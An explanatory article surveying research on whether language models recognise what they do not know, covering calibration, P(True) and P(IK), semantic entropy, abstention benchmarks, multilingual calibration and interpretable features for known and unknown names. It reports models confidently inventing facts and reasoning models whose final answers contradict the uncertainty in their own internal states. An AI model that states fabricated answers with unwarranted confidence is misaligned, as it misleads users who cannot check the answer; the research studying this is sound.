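# Whether language models can recognise the limits of what they know

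## What would it mean for a language model to know what it does not know?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and people use them to look up facts. The models answer many factual questions correctly without searching the web, but they answer others wrongly in the same assured tone, so a reader who does not already know the answer cannot tell which answers are right. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model can recognise where its knowledge ends and tell the user.

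The phrase "knowing what it does not know" covers several abilities. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and found no settled definition of the term for language models. Some researchers use it when a model revises its own draft, and others use it for a model's internal estimate of whether it knows something.

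### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the two main parts of a layer in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so in "The capital of France is" the last position can draw on "France". A feed-forward block then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the numbers already there. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations, and they are specific to the text it is processing. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token at random according to these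 probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probability a language model gives a whole answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token, given the tokens before it. If a model gives "July" a probability of 0.5 and then gives "3" a probability of 0.1, the answer "July 3" has a probability of 0.05. A low probability may mean that the model lacks the fact, or only that the probability is split among several wordings of it, such as "July 3" and "3 July".

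A language model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same from one text to the next. Large models have hundreds of billions of them, and researchers measure how much they can hold in bits per parameter. Ferrando and colleagues describe an influential account of the feed-forward blocks as a kind of memory. In this account, some parameters act as keys that detect patterns in the input, and others add the content associated with those patterns. The output is a weighted sum over all the keys, so a fact need not be stored in any one place.

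Researchers therefore cannot open a model and read a list of its contents, and have to question it instead. They ask for everything the model can state about one starting name, then repeat the request for each new name in the reply. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 collecting 100 million statements from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in this way. According to *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), even a collection this large gives only a lower bound on what a model can state, because the number of statements depends on how researchers ask. Google's Gemma 4, for example, produced about 63,900 statements about San Francisco in Spanish and 51,200 in English. Such collections also contain errors. GPT-6-Luna placed the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near the base, when they are at the top.

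Ordinary training does not attach a source to a fact, so by default a model cannot check a date, for example, by recalling where it came from. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model can answer correctly and still invent the citation. Both groups had to link facts to sources through special training, in which the model learned each document together with an identifier and then practised citing it. Researchers also struggle to find where in its training data a model learned something, which *NanoKnow* (2026) describes as an open research question.

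### One birthday, four stages

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with some 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Between the question and the reply there are four stages, and each can fail separately:

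1. *Storage.* The parameters hold the date, or they do not.
2. *Signal.* Something in the computation differs between questions whose answers the model holds and questions whose answers it lacks, or nothing does.
3. *Use.* The signal changes what the model does next (answer, decline, search the web, reason for longer), or it has no effect.
4. *Report.* The words that reach the user match the signal, or they do not.

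The wrong dates alone do not show which stage failed. But a model that had stored a date would tend to repeat it, so the variation in its answers may be a signal that it did not know the date, though one that did not affect its reply. Three attempts are too few to settle this.

There is better evidence that a model can reach one stage without reaching the next. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Although the models' internal states registered that a problem had no solution, the models failed to decline it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that some reasoning models even expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite final answer.

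A model can also produce a report with no internal signal behind it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that a model may learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, whatever its internal state. They call a report faithful if the confidence it expresses matches the model's internal confidence. A faithful report can still accompany a wrong answer, because the model may be confident in that answer and say so. Asking the model about itself is not enough to test faithfulness, because, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out, genuine introspection and an invented account of it look the same in conversation.

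Researchers therefore look for signs of uncertainty elsewhere too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts the methods into five groups. One group uses the token probabilities, another the activations, and a third the agreement among repeated answers. The other two measure what the model reports about its confidence, either as a stated number or through hedging words such as "probably".

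Researchers study activations with three basic tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as "this answer will be wrong", from a model's activations. A feature is a direction in the activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. Steering means adding or removing such a direction during the computation to see how the output changes. This works because each layer adds to the activations it receives, so a change at one layer carries forward to all later ones, as *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) explains.

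Probing and steering support different conclusions. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information being probed for, but the model may never use it. Steering gives evidence about whether the model uses it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) showed that steering features for known and unknown names could make a model refuse questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it did not.

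### Hallucination, abstention and two ways to score confidence

A hallucination is a fluent, false statement given as fact, but researchers define the term in different ways. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, whereas Yona and colleagues count only errors without a suitable hedge. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. A wrong reply such as "possibly 3 July, but I am not sure" would count as a hallucination in some papers and not in others, so their hallucination rates are hard to compare.

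Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know", though Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers. A model that always abstained would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Abstention helps only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong, so the model needs some score of how likely each answer is to be right.

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the score is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

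Suppose that a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Here are two sets of confidences for the same ten answers:

| Confidences | Six right answers | Four wrong answers | Average confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% each | 60% each | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 95% each | 90% each | 93% | 0.39 | 1 |

The flat confidences, which follow an example from Yona and colleagues, are all 60%. They are perfectly calibrated because 60% of the answers are right, but they don't help find the errors. All 24 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are tied, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 0.5.

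The correct answer has the higher inflated confidence in all 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. But the confidences are poorly calibrated overall. The answers given 95% confidence are all correct, a gap of 5 points, and those given 90% are all wrong, a gap of 90 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of answers, 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39.

With the inflated set, a developer could remove all four errors and keep all six right answers by withholding every answer below 92%. No threshold can do this for the flat set, because any threshold keeps either every answer or none. But a user who saw the inflated percentages would trust four wrong answers rated at 90%. Across 80 real models, Tao and colleagues also found that good calibration did not necessarily bring good ranking.

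Yona and colleagues report that most published AUROCs for factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Three kinds of not knowing

A model can lack an answer because it never learned the fact, because it fails to retrieve a fact stored in its parameters, or because the question has no answer. The best response depends on the reason. A web search helps with a fact the model never learned, and longer reasoning may help it retrieve one it has stored. If the question has no answer, the model should say so or ask what the user meant.

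A single wrong answer doesn't show whether a model lacks a fact or has stored it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test to distinguish the two, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the key name or date and had it supply that detail. To check retrieval, they asked about the same fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model passed only if it got most of its attempts right on every version.

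GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had stored 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts tested. They failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them without intermediate reasoning, and 11–12% with it. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the models may have stored a much smaller share of more obscure facts, such as a little-known scientist's birthday.

Kim and colleagues use a stricter test, without helpful context. They reword the question, vary the instructions and change the settings for sampling tokens. If any version produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible. If none does, the model may never have learned the fact or may be unable to reach it, and they write that nobody can tell which from outside. The tests can give different results for the same fact, because a Wikipedia passage may help the model recall what no rewording does. Whether a model is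 said not to know something therefore depends partly on how hard someone has tried to get the answer out.

Questions can lack an answer for different reasons. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 test questions in six categories. Questions in the first five have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave out a necessary detail, or don't make the user's intention clear. The sixth category covers events after the model's training, but these questions do have answers, so they belong with facts the model never learned. Scores varied widely between datasets. The models, from 2024 and 2025, declined nearly all the questions in one collection of "known unknowns" and almost none in a medical set with missing details.

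Experiments often test only one of these kinds, or mix them. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer hard exam questions and then say, yes or no, whether it thinks it knows how to solve them. The score is the share of questions on which this verdict matches whether the model's answer was correct. The questions require reasoning as well as memory, so a wrong verdict may have nothing to do with a missing fact. A model could also get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and always saying no.

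The wording of a question can also show that it can't be answered. Anyone can tell without searching their memory that a question about the winner of the 2090 World Cup has no answer yet. But the request for Kalai's birthday is worded just like a request for Einstein's, so a model that declines the World Cup question may still invent the birthday.

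## Do the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often it is right?

A language model computes a probability for everything it writes, including a date it has made up. These probabilities exist even when the reply expresses no doubt, so they could help show when the model doesn't know the answer. If they closely match how often the model is right, a low probability is a usable warning that the answer may be wrong.

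There is some reason to expect good calibration. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Training tries to reduce the model's loss, a penalty that is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Overconfident predictions therefore increase the loss. Pre-training produces a base model, which developers then turn into a chatbot through post-training, using example conversations and judgements of which replies are better. Base models and chatbots differ a good deal in calibration.

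### Choosing between lettered options

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, such as who the first US president was, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option's letter as the next token. The questions came from large public collections, including BIG Bench, which mixes many kinds of task, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

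The largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, even on logic puzzles that are hard for language models. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. With lettered options, each answer is a single token, so the model cannot split its probability among several wordings. Calibration got worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. It also got worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which even the 52-billion-parameter model chose too rarely. This weakens the case that calibration amounts to self-knowledge, because a model only has to compare four options to pick the best one, but it has to judge whether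 each one is right to reject them all.

A true-or-false format worked better. Given a question and one proposed answer, the largest model estimated the probability that the answer was true. Its estimates were well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where they were overconfident.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also used the true-or-false format to test models on questions without answer options. The model writes an answer, is given the question again with that answer, and has to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability it gives to "(A)" is called P(True). The researchers tried this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school maths problems and short programs.

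Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model gives that a proposed answer is true, was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than the model's answers in general. That advantage grew with model size. Models were better at sorting right from wrong in the answers of smaller models than in their own, perhaps because a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them helped, at least for short answers.

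A model estimates P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", before it gives any answer. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would be right. For each trivia question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The training target is a success rate, which is not always the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked numbers in that range at random.

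To see whether P(IK) carried over to new tasks, they trained one version on trivia only and another on four tasks, leaving out the maths problems both times. The table gives results for the largest model. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training | Brier, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, four-task training |
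|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was better at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not in arithmetic than in trivia, but its Brier score was worse in arithmetic because the percentages were off. It did worst on questions that asked for a missing word. The model gave nearly all of these a low P(IK), including those it could answer, and predicting 50% every time would have scored better. Training on examples of the task fixed this. But a user's question may not resemble any of the training tasks, and the maths problems are the fairest guide to that case. On those problems, the AUROC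 was 0.752 at best, and training on more tasks changed P(IK) from underconfident to overconfident.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had included no such articles. Misleading hints for maths problems also raised P(IK), though less than good hints did. These results don't establish that P(IK) reflects the model's own knowledge rather than the general difficulty of a question, which Kadavath and colleagues examined separately by comparing two models.

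### What post-training did to GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) charts the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, before and after post-training. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the four answer choices generally matched how often they were correct. Afterwards they no longer did, and OpenAI wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

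Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same thing in a chatbot version of their own models. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred replies, tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They largely fixed the model's calibration on three different tests by raising its temperature, T, to 2.5. This flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so a split of 99% to 1% between two options becomes roughly 86% to 14%. In this model, then, post-training had mostly exaggerated the probabilities without destroying the information in them. The researchers cautioned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

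### From wordings to meanings

Most people do not ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. When a model answers in its own words, its probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Each wording can therefore have a low probability even when the total probability for Paris is high.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. Their method samples ten answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each implies the other, and a second language model makes that judgement. The method then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

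SE(x) = −∑ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Here x is the question, the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. The full version adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the sampled answers in each group. A simpler version uses only the share of the ten answers in each group, so it works on models whose probabilities are hidden. It performed about as well.

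Suppose that a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Some other cases for comparison:

| Ten sampled answers | Share of largest group | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra every time, in any wording | 100% | 0 |
| Six Canberra, three Sydney, one Melbourne | 60% | 0.90 |
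| Ten different cities | 10% | 2.30 |

Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences that all named Canberra would score 2.30 as well, the same as ten different cities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple maths. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The classifier got worse when the questions differed from its training examples, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples. The comparison may slightly overstate semantic entropy's advantage, because the classifier was a simplified stand-in for P(IK), which involves retraining the whole model.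 P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, so it might do better on today's much stronger models.

The grouping can also go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes only 1998. The method put these answers in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

### Why training on tokens can calibrate meanings

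Semantic entropy ranks answers by risk, but a value of 0.90 does not show what share of such answers is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) examines that question using the same kind of groups. It defines a model's semantic confidence as the share of its answers that fall in the largest group, which is 60% in the Canberra example. If a model is calibrated over meanings, the largest group is right on 60% of the questions where it has a 60% share.

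Pre-training doesn't directly train a model to be calibrated over meanings, since its loss is computed on tokens. Yet Nakkiran and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that this calibration should arise anyway. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on each of a batch of questions but is right on only 60% of them. The loss on each question is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true answer. The part of it that depends on this split averages −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3), or 0.696. If the model lowered its top answers to 60% and scaled up all the other answers to match, the average would fall to 0.673, so the overconfident model has missed an easy improvement. The researchers prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this sort, based only on its confidence, would reduce its loss.

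They then assume that pre-training finds any improvement of this sort that is easy to learn. Earlier theory only partly supports this, but the assumption is modest, because the model may still be far from the best possible.

It is less clear whether the adjustment is easy, because the model writes one token at a time. Suppose it has to lower the total probability of answering "Paris", across all possible wordings, from 70% to 60%. Among the candidates for the first token, "Paris" should become less likely and "Rome" more likely, while "The" should stay the same because it doesn't change the odds of the answer being Paris. The model must therefore estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer Paris and how each possible token would change that. The researchers prove that, given these estimates, a small addition to the model's computation is enough to make the correction.

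The training loss has already matched the model's confidence to the facts, so the model only has to predict its own answers, without separately judging whether they are true.

The theory implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer immediately. Post-training with reinforcement learning can break this calibration because it trains the model on a different loss. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its working before answering, can also break it, because the model cannot predict the final answer to a hard maths problem until it has done the working.

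### How the predictions held up

To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of maths problems. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after a chain of thought. This gave more than 650 evaluations.

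Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered straight away, whether in single words or in sentences. This was true even of models with less than a billion parameters, which knew far less but whose answers also varied more. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than weaker ones, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of 2022, where larger models were better calibrated. The result is encouraging for obscure facts because a base model that lacks an answer tends to vary its guesses, though a user who sees only one guess cannot see that variation.

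Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained further on example conversations with the same kind of loss as in pre-training, and one that had also been through direct preference optimisation. This last method uses a different objective to train a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and only the version trained with it was badly miscalibrated. In the abstract of the ICLR conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, but the Mistral comparison suggests a narrower cause, training on preferences. The comparison covers only one family of models, so this needs more testing.

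Chain of thought made the models poorly calibrated on the maths problems, and base models unexpectedly became underconfident. On school maths, a base model's most common final answer was almost always right, but it was often only modestly more common than the other answers. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately. These models were only prompted to show their working, and models trained specifically to reason may behave differently.

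In a further experiment to test the proposed cause, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen base models to predict, right after the question, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. They did this for all three styles of answer on school maths problems. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well, and poorly calibrated where it did badly, as with chains of thought. This fits the theory, but 15 combinations of model and answer style on one set of problems cannot rule out other explanations.

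### When the model repeats one wrong answer

All these sampling methods can detect a model's errors only if the errors vary. A model that answers "Sydney" ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of 0 and a semantic confidence of 100%, as does a model that answers "Canberra" ten times. The methods would have flagged the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, but not the same wrong date given three times.

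For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random numbers used for sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. The definition excludes systematic errors in reasoning and mistakes learned from false statements in the training text. The researchers counted every kind of error in their AUROC of 0.790, and they conclude that confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes in the models they tested. This may not hold for other models, because if post-training concentrates probability on one reply, it could make the model repeat a guess that used to vary.

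Even a perfectly calibrated model will give some wrong answers with high confidence. If its semantic confidence is 95% on each of 1,000 questions, its most likely answer will be wrong on about 50 of them, and nobody can tell from the samples which ones.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues also covers only questions that resemble the training text. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the false answers may be the ones people usually write. Kadavath and colleagues reported good calibration on that set, but the options given to their models included the correct answer. Taking more samples does not expose such misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest rewording the question, as in a cross-examination. This could catch an answer that depends on the phrasing, but not a misconception the model has learned thoroughly.

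### Comparisons across many models

Tao and colleagues compared 80 models on difficult multiple-choice questions and seemingly reached the opposite conclusion about post-training. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were better calibrated than the base models at every size, and they ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably.

The two results concern different quantities, however. Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over a whole response, including a short explanation, instead of using the probability of the answer itself. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and the model gives 30% to the answer letter and 99% to each of the other tokens. The geometric mean is about 97%, which hides the model's doubt about the answer. The researchers also excluded replies that did not follow the format requested in the prompt, which may have affected base models more. Their finding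 is a reason to check what a reported "confidence" measures, but it does not show that post-training leaves the probability of an answer intact.

Apart from comparing base and post-trained models, they found that larger Qwen3 models were better calibrated than smaller ones, though the gains levelled off. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but was poorly calibrated, while the largest Qwen3 model, about 15 points less accurate, had some of the best uncertainty estimates. Models were also better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones in subjects such as maths and physics than in subjects such as law and history, where questions depend mostly on remembering facts. The difference in AUROC averaged more than 10%.

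### Languages with little training text

Most of this evidence comes from English. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, a paper from October 2026, describes earlier studies in which calibration was worse in other languages, especially those with little training text and those least like English.

Post-training is one likely cause. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) examined two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. Training on example conversations in widely used languages made models markedly more confident in low-resource languages as well, with little or no gain in accuracy. This kind of training did little harm to calibration in the Mistral comparison, where the questions were in English. The two results are compatible because the theory predicts calibration only on text like the training data. Label smoothing, which trains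 the model to give the correct token a probability slightly below 100%, reduced the harm without extra data in the low-resource languages.

In November 2026, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* reported a test of 25 models in English and 13 other languages. On the English questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. In the other languages, accuracy dropped about twice as much as confidence. The resulting gap was largest in Swahili, at 3.5 points, followed by Thai and Tamil, at 2.7. The gap came from knowledge questions; on reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points.

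A gap of a few points can matter to a developer who uses the same confidence threshold for every language. When a threshold from English was used unchanged in Tamil, the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 10%, even though the system accepted fewer answers.

Part of the difference between languages may reflect how hard the questions are for the model. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), on African languages, points out that earlier studies compared languages without matching the model's accuracy across them. A model that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10 points on average, while one that is right 60% of the time can be overconfident by up to 40. The language of a question can also keep a model from using knowledge it has. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026), switching to English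 prompts made a Qwen model much more accurate, and often better calibrated, on questions from languages with less training text.

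## Is there something inside a model that marks a name as known or unknown?

Asking a model the same question several times can show that it is unsure, but this misses any wrong answer the model gives every time. Researchers have therefore also examined the model's activations at a name, before it writes any of its reply, for a sign that it recognises the name. They look there because requests for Albert Einstein's birthday and Adam Kalai's differ only in the name, so any difference in how the model handles them must begin at that point.

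### Sparse autoencoders

Any single number in a model's activations usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations in a form people can interpret. It turns them into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original from the few entries that are not:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x stands for the activations, each d is a fixed direction, or feature, and each a is how active that feature is at this position. The constant b is the same for every text. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once, which favours features that each stand for something recognisable. Researchers work out what a feature stands for only after training, from the texts in which it is active.

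In this formula, steering means adding a multiple of d, which raises that feature's a. The researcher chooses the multiple, so steering can push a feature far beyond any value it reaches when the model processes ordinary text.

### Names that Gemma knows and names it doesn't

*Do I Know This Entity?* used ready-made autoencoders for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The researchers first tested which names each model knew. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had the model complete statements such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They labelled a name known if the model got at least two details about it right and unknown if the model got every detail wrong, and they discarded the rest.

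The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess some details correctly, such as a song's genre, and it may have learned facts about a name other than the ones it was tested on. Discarding the middle group also makes the two remaining groups easier to tell apart than the names in ordinary questions would be.

The researchers compared how often each feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active on 70% of unknown names and 10% of known ones, for example, would score 0.6 as a detector of unknown names. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The researchers wanted a signal that worked for more than film titles, so they chose the features whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest.

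This gave one "known" feature and one "unknown" feature for each model. In Gemma 2 2B, the "known" feature responded to Michael Jordan and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the "unknown" feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after August 2024, by which time the models' training data had ended. The table shows how often each feature was active on their titles.

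| Model | "Unknown" feature active | "Known" feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

In all three models the "unknown" feature was active much more often, as it should be. But in the two Gemma models it was inactive on almost half of the songs, and in Gemma 2 9B the "known" feature was active on more than a fifth of them. New songs can share titles with older ones, which may explain some of these errors.

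The researchers also checked whether the features only track how predictable the text is, since the words of a famous title are easy to predict from one another. In a large sample of web text, the features' activity had almost no correlation with the probability the model had given to each token (the highest correlation was 0.067).

### Steering the features

The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour in the chat versions of the models, which developers had trained to decline some questions. They put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and steered it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question, while adding the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often. In one case, with the "known" feature added, it invented details about a non-existent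 player, Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss without steering.

Altering the model's parameters so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction made the model decline far fewer questions. This supports the steering result by showing what happens without the direction.

The autoencoders came from the base models, which had never been trained to decline to answer. Their features still affected the chat models, which suggests that the base models already had a signal for which names they knew and that post-training connected it to declining.

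The effects were weaker in the larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already declined most questions about unknown names, and adding the "known" feature did not make it decline fewer. The results could also depend on the strength of the steering. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B answered that Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player unknown to the model, was born in Berlin. With moderate steering, it replied that it had no access to such information. With somewhat stronger steering, it called him a professional soccer player, and at very high strengths its replies became garbled.

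### Recall and self-report

The features affected more than whether the model declined to answer. When a model recalls a fact about a name, early attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) gather the whole name into its last token. Later heads extract facts from that token and carry them to the position where the answer begins. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these later heads retrieved tokens such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" from the name of the basketball player Kawhi Leonard.

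These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced this attention, even for known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. The features may therefore influence how well the model can recall a fact, as well as whether it gives an answer. The evidence was mixed in Gemma 2 9B, where the top "unknown" feature reduced attention significantly more than a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-best one did so in nine.

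The researchers also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even when it did not know the name. Adding the "unknown" feature to known names weakened this preference, and adding the "known" feature to unknown names strengthened it, but the researchers describe the effect as slight. The feature that made the model decline almost every question therefore had much less influence on its answers about its own knowledge. This comparison is rough, because one experiment counted refusals and the other measured a shift between two answers.

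### A second feature that predicts errors

A model can recognise a film and still get its running time wrong, so the researchers also looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, and removed the questions it declined to answer. They then read its activations after the question but before the first word of the answer.

The best feature separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, and was more active when the model was about to make a mistake. In ordinary text it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The score is near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues reported for factual questions, so this feature alone would be a weak filter for wrong answers. Other researchers have trained probes specifically to predict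 wrong answers.

### The same pattern in other models

Two other papers found similar signals. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) used a different dataset and found directions associated with made-up facts about unknown names. Steering the models along these directions changed their behaviour with little other disruption. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the search for a familiarity feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers.

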